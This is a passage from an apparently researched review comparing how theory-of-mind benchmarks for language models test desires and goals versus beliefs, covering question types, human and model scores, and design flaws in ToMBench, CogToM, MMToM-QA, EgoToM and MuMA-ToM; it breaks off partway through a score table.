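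Existing tests probably ask more about beliefs than desires partly because belief questions are easy to generate automatically. A program can move people and objects between rooms, record who was present at each move, and work out what everyone believes by a fixed rule. ToMi and HI-TOM, two well-known belief benchmarks, consist of stories generated from templates in this way. No equally simple rule gives the desire behind a series of actions, so the tester has to either use something like the inverse-planning calculation or state the desire in the story. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that most methods for improving models also deal with belief questions.

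### Four kinds of desire question

Two benchmarks designed to cover the whole of theory of mind test desires more fully, though both have more questions about beliefs. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions, written in Chinese and translated into English with GPT-4. Of these, 882 are about belief and 180 about desire. CogToM has 8,513 questions, most of them drafted by GPT-5.1 and then checked by people. It has 1,748 questions in tasks only about belief and 944 in tasks only about desire.

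Both benchmarks use the four kinds of desire question in ATOMS. The examples below all appear in CogToM.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepant desires (people want different things) | Ayaka tastes a carrot, some broccoli and a cookie, and likes only the broccoli. She asks you for more. You love cookies and dislike the other two. What do you hand her? | Broccoli |
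| Multiple desires (one person wants several things) | Tom finds some money and wonders how to use it. His aunt then offers to pay him for picking apples, and he agrees. What will he do afterwards? | Go to a shop and buy things |
| Effects of desires on actions and emotions | Xiaohong, who is six, badly wants to go to an amusement park. Her father says it will be noisy. How should she persuade him? | Find information showing that parks have reduced their noise |
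| Conflict between desire and action | Xiaoli loves her father's braised pork, which takes a long time to cook. He asks if she wants some and she says no. Why? | She doesn't want to put him to so much trouble |

Even here the categories are uncertain. The amusement-park story is in both benchmarks in almost the same words, but Chen, Wu and colleagues classify it under the effects of desires, as in the table, and Tong and colleagues under discrepant desires, because Xiaohong and her father want different things.

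### Scores on desire and belief

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and had 20 graduate students answer the Chinese questions between them. The next table compares the percentages of correct answers from the students and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on those questions. The last two rows give each kind of question equal weight.

| Questions | Number | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
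| Multiple desires | 20 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Conflict between desire and action | 40 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Effects of desires | 100 | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| Discrepant desires | 20 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| All desire questions | 180 | 79.8 | 69.7 |
| All belief questions | 882 | 89.3 | 84.1 |

GPT-4 scored about 14 points lower on desire than on belief. The students also scored lower on desire, by almost 10 points, so most of GPT-4's drop probably came from the desire questions being harder, rather than from the model being worse at understanding desires.

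Some of the questions are debatable. In the amusement-park story, one of the options marked wrong is to suggest going on a weekday, when the park is quieter, which answers the father's objection at least as well as the official answer does. ToMBench reports that its writers agreed on only 95% of the persuasion questions, compared with 100% of the belief questions. For Tong and colleagues' own set of persuasion questions, the two annotators always agreed with each other, but they rejected GPT-5.1's answer 17% of the time.

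The remaining difference of about five points is weak evidence because some categories are small. The discrepant desires category has 20 questions, so each is worth five points. The students got 14 right, GPT-4 got 10, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 14. Averaged over all ten models, scores in Chinese were 55% for desire and 61% for belief, again a smaller gap than the students showed.

The order is different in CogToM. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, including GPT-5.1. Most scores on the desire tasks were between 80% and 95%, while belief scores varied much more between models. The questions changed as well as the models, so this doesn't mean that models learned to understand desires between 2024 and 2026. More than half of CogToM's desire questions come from one task, about people such as the twins Luna and Lluvia. For their birthday,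 Luna wants hotpot and Lluvia wants steamed fish. The model has to say which restaurant Luna would choose, or how Lluvia would feel if the family went for hotpot. CogToM's belief tasks include questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, and models averaged about 15 points lower on some of these than on simpler belief questions.

CogToM also lacks a human score to compare with the models' scores. Tong and colleagues report how often two annotators chose the same answer, but the annotators' judgments also helped determine the correct answers. Unlike with ToMBench, readers therefore can't tell how much of a difference between categories would also appear in people's scores.

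### A toddler's mistake in a language model

CogToM's task about Ayaka and the broccoli, a written version of Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment, was much harder for the models than its other desire tasks. The 22 models averaged about 60% on it, compared with about 95% on the multiple desires task. Annotators agreed on every question, so ambiguity is not a good explanation for the lower score.

Some of the older models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama-2-7B scored below 20% and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%. A score of 5% is too low to be random, so something in the question is leading the model to a particular wrong answer, most likely the cookies. Repacholi and Gopnik's 14-month-olds made the same mistake with the crackers.

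The cause may be different here. The only craving comes from a sentence in the question saying that "you" love cookies. That sentence comes just before the request for an answer, so a weak model may simply pick the food most recently described as liked. A tester could check this by moving the sentence to the start of the story, or by making a third person the one who loves cookies. If the errors depended on where the sentence appeared, they would reflect careless reading and have little to do with desire.

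### Reasoning from a desire and inferring one

Most of the desire questions in these benchmarks begin with a known desire. For example, Luna wants hotpot, and Xiaohong wants to go to the amusement park. Ayaka doesn't state a general preference, but she says that the broccoli is delicious and the other foods are not. The model then has to predict an action, an emotion or a good argument, which in inverse planning terms uses only the forward model.

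Questions like the one about the braised pork require a little more inference. Xiaoli's love of the dish is stated, so the model has to work out what stronger desire explains her refusal. But the story contains a heavy hint (the dish "takes a lot of time to make"), and the model chooses from four options.

CogToM does have questions that require the model to infer a goal from an action, but Tong and colleagues put them under intention. In one, based on the experiments in which children complete an adult's failed action, Kazuha stands in front of some bamboo and swings a sword. The sword narrowly misses the bamboo and scratches a passing cat, and Kazuha thinks he has not achieved his goal. The model has to choose an action that would achieve it, and the correct answer is to cut the bamboo with an axe. The model is not told that Kazuha wanted to cut the bamboo, so it must infer this from where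 he stood and how he swung, without mistaking the result for his goal.

A high score on the desire questions in ToMBench or CogToM is therefore poor evidence that a model could infer what the woman in the kitchen is looking for. It mainly shows that the model can use a desire once it is given one. A tester interested in goals would need to look at the individual questions, because the category names do not separate inferring a desire from using one.

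### Wants and motives in other language research

Researchers have asked language models about desires for years without calling the subject theory of mind. In 2018 Hannah Rashkin, Maarten Sap and colleagues released Event2Mind, a collection of 25,000 short descriptions of everyday events. For each event, people wrote why someone might do it and how those involved might feel. For instance, someone who drinks coffee in the morning probably wants to wake up. Models had to produce motives and feelings for events they had not seen.

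A larger collection, ATOMIC, followed in 2019. It contains 877,000 pieces of everyday knowledge in the form "if this happens, then that is likely", some about why a person does something and what they will want next. In the same year, Sap and colleagues used ATOMIC to build Social IQa, a benchmark of about 38,000 multiple-choice questions about social situations. Some are about a person's motive, and others are about what the person will want to do afterwards. Social IQa has far more questions than ToMBench and CogToM combined.

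In an older line of work, Snigdha Chaturvedi and colleagues trained programs in 2016 to read a story passage in which someone wants something and decide whether they get it. Here too the desire is stated, and the hard part is following what happens next.

Reviews of theory-of-mind tests can easily miss this work. Ma and colleagues concentrated on benchmarks explicitly designed to test theory of mind or the inference of hidden mental states. They included Social IQa but classified it under intention and emotion, so it isn't part of their count for desire.

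This research weakens the claim that desires have had little attention, but it covers only part of what a theory-of-mind test should. Event2Mind and Social IQa mostly require knowledge of what people usually want when they do something. An observer who applies Bayes' rule needs this knowledge to set the starting probabilities, but the right answer on these tests seldom depends on what a particular person has or hasn't seen. A model could learn that people open kitchen cabinets to get food or plates, and still fail to account for the fact that this woman has just walked past an apple.

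### How far the claim holds

Psychologists who test young children have clearly studied beliefs more than desires, and so have researchers who write story-based benchmarks for language models. The claim that beliefs have been studied more is much weaker when the comparison is with goals. Ma and colleagues' categories of desire and intention together cover 12 of the 21 benchmarks, two more than belief does. The claim is wrong for research on inverse planning, because Baker and colleagues modelled people's inferences about goals first and added uncertain beliefs later.

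Few questions require a language model to infer an unstated desire from a series of actions while also considering what the person knew. Stories about baristas and birthday dinners rarely require this, and neither do lists of common motives. Video-based tests come closest, including the two set in simulated homes and EgoToM, which uses footage from wearable cameras. Their papers mostly use the word "goal" for what they test, so a count of tests for "desire" can miss them.

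## How to write goal questions about household videos

MMToM-QA includes questions about both goals and beliefs in the same scenes, which few other tests do. Jin and colleagues built it from 134 videos of a simulated person looking for an everyday object at home. It has 600 questions, 300 about what the person believes and 300 about what they are trying to get. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50%. A tester can give a model the video, a written description of the home and the person's actions, or both. Only multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, can use the video.

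### Making the videos and the answers

The videos come from VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of furnished flats. For each video, a program picks a flat, gives the person an object to find, and plans the search. The person can see everything in the room except what is inside closed containers, and she revises her beliefs as she looks. On average, a flat has about 16 containers and surfaces and 26 objects, and a video shows 36 actions.

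A second program, the "ideal observer", works out the answers. It has a record of what the person has seen and access to the program that plans her search. At each step, it rules out the possible goals and beliefs that would have led her to act differently. A question then pairs one possibility that remains with one that the program has ruled out. GPT-4 rewords the description to read more naturally.

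The correct answer therefore need not be the object the person is looking for. Suppose she wants a salmon and has just seen a bag of crisps in a cabinet but not taken it. The question might offer crisps and a condiment bottle, and the bottle would count as correct because nothing she has done rules it out. This is sensible because someone who has watched only half a search can't know the true goal, so using that goal as the answer would sometimes mean marking good reasoning wrong.

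### The seven question types

There are 100 questions of each belief type and 75 of each goal type. The examples below come from Jin and colleagues, in shortened form.

| Type | What happens | Question | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Elizabeth is about to open a fridge that contains wine | If she wants wine, does she think there is some in the fridge? | Yes |
| False belief | Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains no cupcake | If she wants a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? | Yes |
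| Long-term belief | Charles passes the fridge without opening it and goes on searching elsewhere | If he wants salmon, does he think there is some in the fridge? | No |
| Goal given true belief | James opens a fridge containing apples, closes it, and later walks to a cabinet that contains wine | Does he want wine or an apple? | Wine |
| Goal given false belief | Mark walks to a cabinet that contains a water glass | If he thinks there is no water glass in it, does he want a water glass or a cupcake? | A cupcake |
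| Goal given updated belief | Mary opens a cabinet containing crisps, then closes it | Does she want crisps or a condiment bottle? | A condiment bottle |
| Goal given future actions | William opens and closes one cabinet, then walks towards another | Does he want a wine glass or a dish bowl? | A dish bowl |

The questions about Elizabeth and Jennifer have the same answer because someone who opens a container to look for something presumably thinks it may be in there, whatever the container holds. The question about Charles depends on a longer stretch of the video. He still hasn't found any salmon and hasn't gone back to the fridge, which suggests he doesn't expect to find it there.

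James and Mary have each seen one of the two objects and left it where it was. Mark's question includes his belief that the cabinet has no water glass in it, so he has no reason to go there for one. Jin and colleagues designed William's question to require looking ahead. The cabinet he is approaching contains only an apple, but he is walking towards the side of the kitchen with the dishwasher, which has a dish bowl inside. Only the video shows which way he is heading.

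### One goal question in full

Emily walks from the bathroom to the kitchen. In the video, she can see a wine glass on a kitchen table and walks past without picking it up. According to the text, she then opens the sixth cabinet, closes it and goes towards the fourth. The text also lists a cupcake in the microwave. The cabinets it describes hold water glasses, wine, a condiment bottle and crisps, but no cupcakes. At the end of the clip, she is near the microwave. Is she trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass?

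If Emily wanted a wine glass, she should have stopped searching when she reached the one on the table. Unless she didn't notice it, she had no reason to open one cabinet and then head for another. If she wants a cupcake, all three actions are reasonable, because she hasn't seen one yet and doesn't know that the cabinets have none. Her belief that a cabinet might contain a cupcake is false, but it explains what she does. She may well try the microwave next.

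The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether she noticed the glass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who wants a wine glass and has seen this one would do each of the three things with probability 0.1, while a person who hasn't yet seen what she wants would do each with probability 0.5. The likelihood of all three actions is then 0.1³ = 0.001 for the wine glass and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the cupcake, which favours the cupcake by 125 to 1. If there is a 0.1 chance that she missed the glass, the value that best fitted people's judgments in Baker and colleagues' work, the likelihood for the wine glass becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0134, and the odds fall to about 9 to 1. If the two goals were initially equally probable, the cupcake now has a probability of 0.90. The cupcake is still the clear answer, but the two additional actions add much less evidence than they seemed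 to, because a single oversight would explain all three.

Jin and colleagues use Emily's question to show that a model must combine the video with the text to answer confidently. But the video alone nearly settles the question, since it makes the wine glass unlikely and leaves only one other option. The text adds that a cupcake is near where she is going. Over the whole test, though, people needed both. They answered 88.5% of goal questions correctly with the video and text, 74.0% with text alone and 64.6% with video alone.

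### How people and models scored in 2024

Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people online, who together answered a random sample of 120 questions. Five people answered each question in each format. The models answered all 600 questions. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the text and eight still frames from each clip. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question type | People, video and text | GPT-4V, video and text | People, text only | GPT-4, text only |
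|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 95.8 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| False belief | 96.7 | 13.0 | 95.8 | 12.0 |
| Long-term belief | 100 | 59.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| **All belief questions** | **97.5** | **55.3** | **91.0** | **62.0** |
| Goal given true belief | 90.0 | 56.0 | 85.8 | 48.0 |
| Goal given false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 | 42.7 |
| Goal given updated belief | 83.3 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 2.7 |
| Goal given future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 68.3 | 42.7 |
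| **All goal questions** | **88.5** | **34.7** | **74.0** | **34.0** |

These models date from 2023, and their scores are out of date but still show how an average can mislead. On beliefs, GPT-4V had a near-perfect score when the belief was true and a very low one when it was false, which combined to 55.3%, a result that looks like guessing. The model mostly answered according to what was really in the container, much as a three-year-old does in the Sally-Anne test.

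The human scores come from a sample of 120 questions, with about 17 of each type, so a difference of a few points between two types means little. A text-only model should be compared with the text-only human score, because people reading the description can't see which table Emily walked past or which way William was heading. Without the video, human scores fell by 14.5 points on goals but only 6.5 on beliefs.

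### What a score of 4% means

A model that guessed on the 75 questions like Mary's would get 37 or 38 right on average. GPT-4V got 3, and the probability of scoring that low by guessing is about two in a billion billion.

In each question, one option is an object in the container that the person has just closed, and the other is not. GPT-4V answered 72 of 75 questions wrong, so it must have reliably distinguished the two options and then chosen the wrong one. Reversing all its answers would give a score of 96%, well above the human score of 83.3%. A habit of choosing option (a) could produce such a low score only if (a) were almost always wrong.

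Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V treated only the things in the container the person opened as possible goals. Their other results support this. When GPT-4V had only the video, without the written list of the contents, it scored 48% on these questions. GPT-4, which had only the text, got 2 of the 75 right. The list seems to have led both models to the wrong object.

A model that follows no rule can score higher than one that follows a wrong rule. GPT-J, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4, scored 52.3% on the goal questions, compared with GPT-4's 34.0%, apparently because it was guessing. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it understood goals better.

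Wrong rules can also cancel out right ones in an average score. When Jin and colleagues showed GPT-4 two sample questions with answers before each test question, it scored 100% on questions like Mark's and 0% on questions like Mary's. Its average on goals rose from 34.0% to 54.3%, which on its own would suggest that GPT-4 had gone from following a wrong rule to guessing. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score on questions like Mark's from 42.7% to 5.3%. A tester who reports only the average for goals would miss these differences between question types.

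### Searches by real people

In the main test, a program plans every search, so models might fail because the simulated person moves oddly. To check this, Jin and colleagues asked three people who had never used the simulator to steer the simulated person through two new flats and look for assigned objects. This produced 40 videos and 120 questions, half of them about goals.

GPT-4V scored 52.7% on beliefs and 45.0% on goals. It got 2 of 15 questions like Mary's right, as did GPT-4 with only the text, so the error doesn't depend on the program's style of searching. Other results were less stable. GPT-4V scored 73.3% on questions like Mark's, up from 26.7% in the main test, and the small number of questions can't explain so large a change. The rule it used for those questions, whatever it was, didn't carry over from one set of flats to the other.

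Jin and colleagues made this set mainly to check that BIP-ALM, their inverse-planning method, also worked on human behaviour. It includes people's real routes and mistakes about where things are, but not their real motives, because someone told to find a plate is unlikely to stop for a snack or change her mind.

### Scores of later models

Three later papers give scores for newer models without special help, though each changed the test slightly. Zhang and colleagues used all 600 questions and combined the video and text information into one written account. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used 200 text questions and replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters, such as "Object E". In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 50 text questions of each type and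 asked the models to reason step by step.

| Source | Model | Beliefs (%) | Goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 51.3 | 36.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.7 | 33.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 57.0 | 44.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 73.5 | 24.5 |
| | o3-mini, high effort | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| | o1, medium effort | 94.1 | 60.2 |
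| Yi and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 70.6 | 42.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 85.3 | 43.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o appears in all three papers. Depending on the format and the prompt, its belief score in the table ranges from 55.7% to 85.3% and its goal score from 32.3% to 43.5%. The format accounts for so much of this difference that comparing scores across papers isn't a reliable way to measure how much models have improved.

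The best of these models now do well on the belief questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.3%, slightly above the 91.0% that people scored with only the text. On the goal questions it scored 51.5% (103 of 200), compared with 74.0% for people and about 50% for guessing. It may have been guessing, or it may have been right on some types of goal question and consistently wrong on others, as GPT-4 was. Yi and colleagues report only one goal score for each model, so either is possible.

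o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. o1 has the highest goal score in the table, but R1's 24.5% is far below chance, so longer reasoning does not reliably remove the wrong rule. Kim and colleagues also read through the errors that models made when using their own method, which has a model propose and weigh hypotheses about the person's thoughts. The models often decided that someone was looking for an object she kept coming across and ignoring, which is the same mistake as GPT-4V's.

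*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) argues that the gap arises because questions like Elizabeth's and Jennifer's rely on general knowledge, which larger models have more of, while goal questions and questions like Charles's benefit from training aimed at theory of mind. This explanation fits the table, but the short belief questions also need very little reasoning once a model stops answering with what is true instead of what the person believes.

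As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published MMToM-QA scores for any model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in 2025, so we don't know how well current models answer the benchmark's goal questions. The nearest results are about beliefs. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models written accounts of people working together in a simulated home and asked where each person believed various objects were. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.4% of these beliefs right, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%. The questions were not multiple-choice, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those above. None of the questions required a model to work out what someone was trying to get.

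Some researchers who use MMToM-QA leave out its goal questions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), for example, used only the belief half when it looked for traces of other people's beliefs in a model's internal activity.

### What each question supplies

Every belief question begins with a goal, as in "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine". Of the four types of goal question, only Mark's begins with a belief. In the other 225 goal questions, the model has to infer the relevant beliefs, which is more work in inverse planning because the observer has to consider every belief that might go with each goal.

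In practice the extra work is often smaller than this suggests. Mary has just looked into the cabinet, so she almost certainly knows about the crisps. Goal questions mostly add the need to keep track of what the person has seen. James opened the fridge with the apples in it several actions before the question, and the cabinet he is now approaching contains both apples and wine. A model that doesn't use the earlier fridge opening has no basis for choosing the wine. Elizabeth's question requires only the facts that she wants wine and is about to open the fridge.

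A tester could make the two halves more alike by pairing each belief question that states the goal with a goal question about the same moment that states the belief. This can make the goal question too easy. In Mark's type, the stated belief rules out one of the two options almost by itself, so the model hardly needs his actions to answer.

### Whether fixed rules would work

Because each question type has a strict definition, we can check which simple rules would answer all of its questions. In the belief half, always answering "yes, she thinks it is in there" is right for every question like Elizabeth's and Jennifer's. That scores 66.7%, higher than GPT-4 (62.0%) and GPT-4V (55.3%) in the main 2024 results. Given the definitions, a slightly longer rule gets all 300 questions right by answering "yes" if the question is about the container the person is about to open and "no" otherwise.

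For goal questions, the obvious rule is to choose the object the person has not yet seen. This works for every question like James's and Mary's, because by definition the right answer is unseen and the wrong one is something the person has left behind. The rule doesn't help with questions like Mark's, since he may have seen neither object, but a model can answer those by rejecting whichever object he thinks is missing from the cabinet. A model that follows both rules can answer 225 of the 300 goal questions (75%) correctly without attempting those like William's.

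William's question was supposed to require reasoning about his path, but the "not yet seen" rule answers it too. The first cabinet he opened had a wine glass in it, and he left the glass there, so you can choose the dish bowl without knowing where the dishwasher is. The definition of this question type doesn't guarantee that the wrong option is something the person has already seen, so the rule may fail on some of the other 74 questions of this type.

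A model has to keep track of what the person has seen to choose the unseen object, so doing that is more than a trick. But for questions like Mary's, the even simpler rule of rejecting anything in the container the person has just closed also works. A model could learn this rule from a few examples and go from 4% to 100% without getting any better at inferring goals. GPT-4 scored perfectly on questions like Mark's after just two examples, which suggests how easily this could happen.

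### Objects in odd places

The simulated flats also contain some strange arrangements, such as cupcakes and a remote control in a bedroom cabinet, which can make the official answer debatable. In one question that Yi and colleagues discuss, a woman opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave, which has crisps in it. The question is whether she wants the crisps or a remote control, and the official answer is the remote control, because she left the crisps. GPT-4o, which in this case also had a checked record of everything she had seen, first reasoned that she might want something other than the crisps. It then chose the crisps because nothing she had done suggested that she wanted a remote control.

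Yi and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, but people don't usually look for a remote control in a microwave. Suppose someone who wants crisps would open the microwave with probability 0.2 and, having found crisps there, leave them with probability 0.05. The probability of both actions is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If someone who wants a remote control would open the microwave with probability 0.01 and then leave the crisps with probability 0.95, the probability of both is 0.0095, so the two goals explain the actions about equally well. The official answer, the remote control, is clearly right only if someone would be as likely to look for it in the microwave as to look for crisps there. The probability of both actions is then 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which favours the remote control by 19 to 1.

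Kim and colleagues replaced names with letters to avoid this problem. This works, but it removes the everyday knowledge an observer would normally use to judge which goals are likely before anyone moves. A tester could instead put objects where people usually keep them, or state at the start of each question that objects in the flat could be anywhere.

### Questions that need the actions

Fixed rules work on MMToM-QA because its goal questions are almost all about people who have not yet found what they want. A tester can defeat these rules by adding questions in which the person has already seen the object they want. In the simplest kind, a woman enters the kitchen, sees a wine glass on the far table and walks straight towards it, passing a closed cabinet that contains a cupcake. She probably wants the wine glass, even though she has seen it and hasn't seen the cupcake.

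A harder kind of question is based on the example of the student who went around the building to look for a better food truck and then came back. A woman passes an apple, opens the cabinet where she expects to find wine, sees that there is none, and returns to the apple on the counter. An observer should answer "the apple" when asked what she is trying to get now, and "the wine" when asked what she was trying to get when she opened the cabinet. If half the questions were of these kinds and half were like Mary's, a model that always chose the unseen object would score about 50%, as would one that always chose the object in plain view.

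## How to compare goal scores with belief scores

On MMToM-QA, language models do much better on beliefs than on goals. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, found this again with GPT-5.4, a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 got 98.0% of the belief questions right and 49.7% of the goal questions. But on EgoToM models do much better on goals, and on MuMA-ToM GPT-5.4 does about equally well on both. The results differ so much because the goal and belief questions also differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to reject the wrong options.

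### First-person videos of daily life

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made at Meta from Ego4D, a large collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. It has 351 questions about the camera wearer's goal, 334 about a belief and 354 about what the wearer will do next. The model gets either the video up to a chosen moment, as still frames, or a written list of the wearer's actions up to then.

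Li and colleagues wrote a sample to guide the process, and it shows what the answers look like. In it, a woman who is sewing picks up a pair of scissors. Her goal is to sew a piece of cloth, and she believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. Her next actions are to trim the thread and pass it through the needle.

In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) read the original scores off Li and colleagues' charts and tested newer models. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and some of the models answered correctly.

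| Who answered | What they were given | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Last 30 seconds of video | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 frames from the last 30 seconds | 87 | 53 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | List of actions from the last 30 seconds | 80 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 frames from the whole clip | 86.0 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 24 frames from the whole clip | 87.0 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
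| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24 frames from the whole clip | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24 frames from the whole clip | 68.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| Random guessing | – | 33 | 25 | 25 |

Given enough context, most of the models Li and colleagues tested scored above 80% on goals, compared with almost 90% for people. On beliefs, the models scored only about 50%, compared with about 70% for people. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models Liu and colleagues tested, still got only 51.3% of the beliefs right.

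The human scores come from four people at Meta who knew nothing about the project and watched the videos at 1.5 times normal speed. They answered 225 questions. If these were split evenly among the three types, the margin of error is about ±10 points for the belief score and ±7 for the goal score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's two-point shortfall on goals is therefore too small to show a real difference. Its 25-point shortfall on beliefs is too large to dismiss as sampling error, although the four people may not be typical.

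### Why the goals in EgoToM are easier

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both the right and the wrong answers. The model first read a written account of a five-minute clip and picked a moment when the camera wearer moved on to something new. It then wrote the correct answers, which gave the wearer's goal, the wearer's next actions and the belief that led to them, based on what the wearer did afterwards.

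GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers after seeing only the account up to the chosen moment. For goals, it could invent any plausible goal other than the true one. For beliefs, it had to invent other things that a person with the true goal might believe. In the sewing example, the wrong goals could be to wrap a present or to repair a lamp, which anyone who has noticed the needle and cloth can reject. The wrong beliefs could be that the thread is too short or has a knot in it, and knowing that she is sewing doesn't help to rule those out.

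The goal questions also have three options, while the belief questions have four. GPT-4 Turbo kept proposing wrong goals that were easy to spot, such as demonstrating the activity to a class, so Li and colleagues filtered these out by keyword and dropped one option from each goal question.

The goals are also much less specific. GPT-4 Turbo was told to write "high-level and brief" goals, and the people who checked the questions accepted a goal if it described the whole clip, so the right answer is often just the activity in progress. GPT-4 Turbo got 78% of the goals right from the last frame alone, compared with 87% from 20 frames. In MMToM-QA, by contrast, a single frame of Emily near the microwave doesn't show that she walked past a wine glass.

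Li and colleagues give a similar explanation. A goal holds for a long time, so an observer can work it out from a general impression of the scene, whereas a belief depends on the details of a particular moment. Their example is a lawn mower owner who has already checked the oil tank and so is unlikely to think the oil is low.

The belief questions also differ from false-belief tests because nothing in the procedure makes the belief false. In one clip, someone is assembling a computer, and the right answer is that they believe it needs more components, which it does. The hard part is choosing which of several sensible beliefs led to the wearer's next action. This is close to asking what happens next, and models tended to get the belief and action questions about the same moment right or wrong together.

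Nobody asked the wearers what they were thinking, so the answer key may be wrong about some of their beliefs. A woman who trims a thread may think it is too thick, but she may also think it is frayed. Li and colleagues removed questions in which a wrong option was partly right, but they acknowledge that people hold several beliefs at once and that a single correct answer can be too rigid. Some reasonable answers from people and models may therefore have been marked wrong.

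A tester can avoid this by deciding the answer before filming. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, gave 348 people scripts to act out. In one, the person puts an object in a recycling bin and then looks at a second object, and the recorded goal is to find out whether the second object can be recycled. The same method could work for beliefs. A tester could let someone put their keys in a drawer, move the keys while that person is out of the room, and film the person coming back to look for them.

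### When the model writes its own answer

Liu and colleagues also had three models answer EgoToM questions in their own words instead of choosing from options. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were both true and informative for 20.2% of the goal questions and 28.1% of the belief questions, the reverse of the multiple-choice result. The other two models also did worse on goals than on beliefs.

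Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored low on goals mostly because they often didn't answer the question. The judges rated 75.5% of Gemini's answers about goals as true but only 35.3% as informative. For Qwen, the figures were 76.1% and 14.2%. For a video of someone painting playground equipment, Qwen's answer was that there was no information about the photographer's future goals and that the video only showed a person painting a bench. The correct answer was to finish painting the equipment. The third model, LLaVA-Next-Video, usually gave wrong answers. The judges rated all of its answers about goals as informative, but only 8.5% as both informative and true.

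The wording of the question probably contributed to the low scores for written answers. Liu and colleagues called the wearer a "photographer" and asked about their "future goal", which sounds like a question about a career. LLaVA-Next-Video answered that the person painting wanted to become a professional photographer. The multiple-choice options show what sort of goal the tester has in mind. The low scores for written answers are therefore weak evidence that models find goals harder than beliefs, but they do show that the options helped the models a lot. Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar gap with their scripted goals, where GPT-4.1 scored 88% when it chose from four options and 55% when it wrote the goal itself.

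### Scenes with two people

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of simulated home as MMToM-QA but puts two people in it. It has 900 questions about 225 interactions. A third are about beliefs, a third about social goals (whether one person is trying to help or hinder the other), and a third about what one person thinks the other wants. Each question has three options. The video shows part of each interaction, and the text supplies the rest, such as what the two people say.

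| Type | What happens | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | John asks where the beer is. Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there | If Mary was trying to hinder John, where is she least likely to have thought the beer was? | On the coffee table |
| Social goal | Kevin wants a magazine. Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, which has no magazine in it | If Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, was she helping Kevin, hindering him or indifferent? | Hindering him |
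| Belief about another's goal | David puts a book on a desk. Sarah moves it to the coffee table | What did Sarah think David wanted, and was she helping or hindering him? | She thought he wanted the book on the coffee table, and she was helping him |

If Mary wanted to mislead John, she would have sent him somewhere she thought had no beer, so she helped him by accident. The question has to specify that she was trying to hinder him, because otherwise an observer would assume she knew where the beer was and was being helpful. Jessica's question has to specify what she knew, since she might have been trying to help and been wrong about the cabinet. An observer faces the same trade-off between goals and beliefs in inverse planning, and Shi and colleagues deal with it by fixing one while asking about the other.

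Each option in the question about Sarah pairs a belief with a motive, and only one pair makes sense. She wouldn't take the book off the desk to help David if she thought he wanted it there, and she wouldn't put it on the coffee table to hinder him if she thought that was where he wanted it.

MMToM-QA's goal questions are about which object a person is looking for, EgoToM's are mostly about which activity a person is doing, and MuMA-ToM's are about social goals, meaning one person's attitude towards another. The question about Mary, for example, is about her attitude towards John, who says he wants the beer. A model could be good at any one of these kinds of question and bad at the others.

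### Scores on MuMA-ToM

Three papers give scores by question type for models without special help. Yi and colleagues and Liao and colleagues published their tests in 2026.

| Source | Who answered | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
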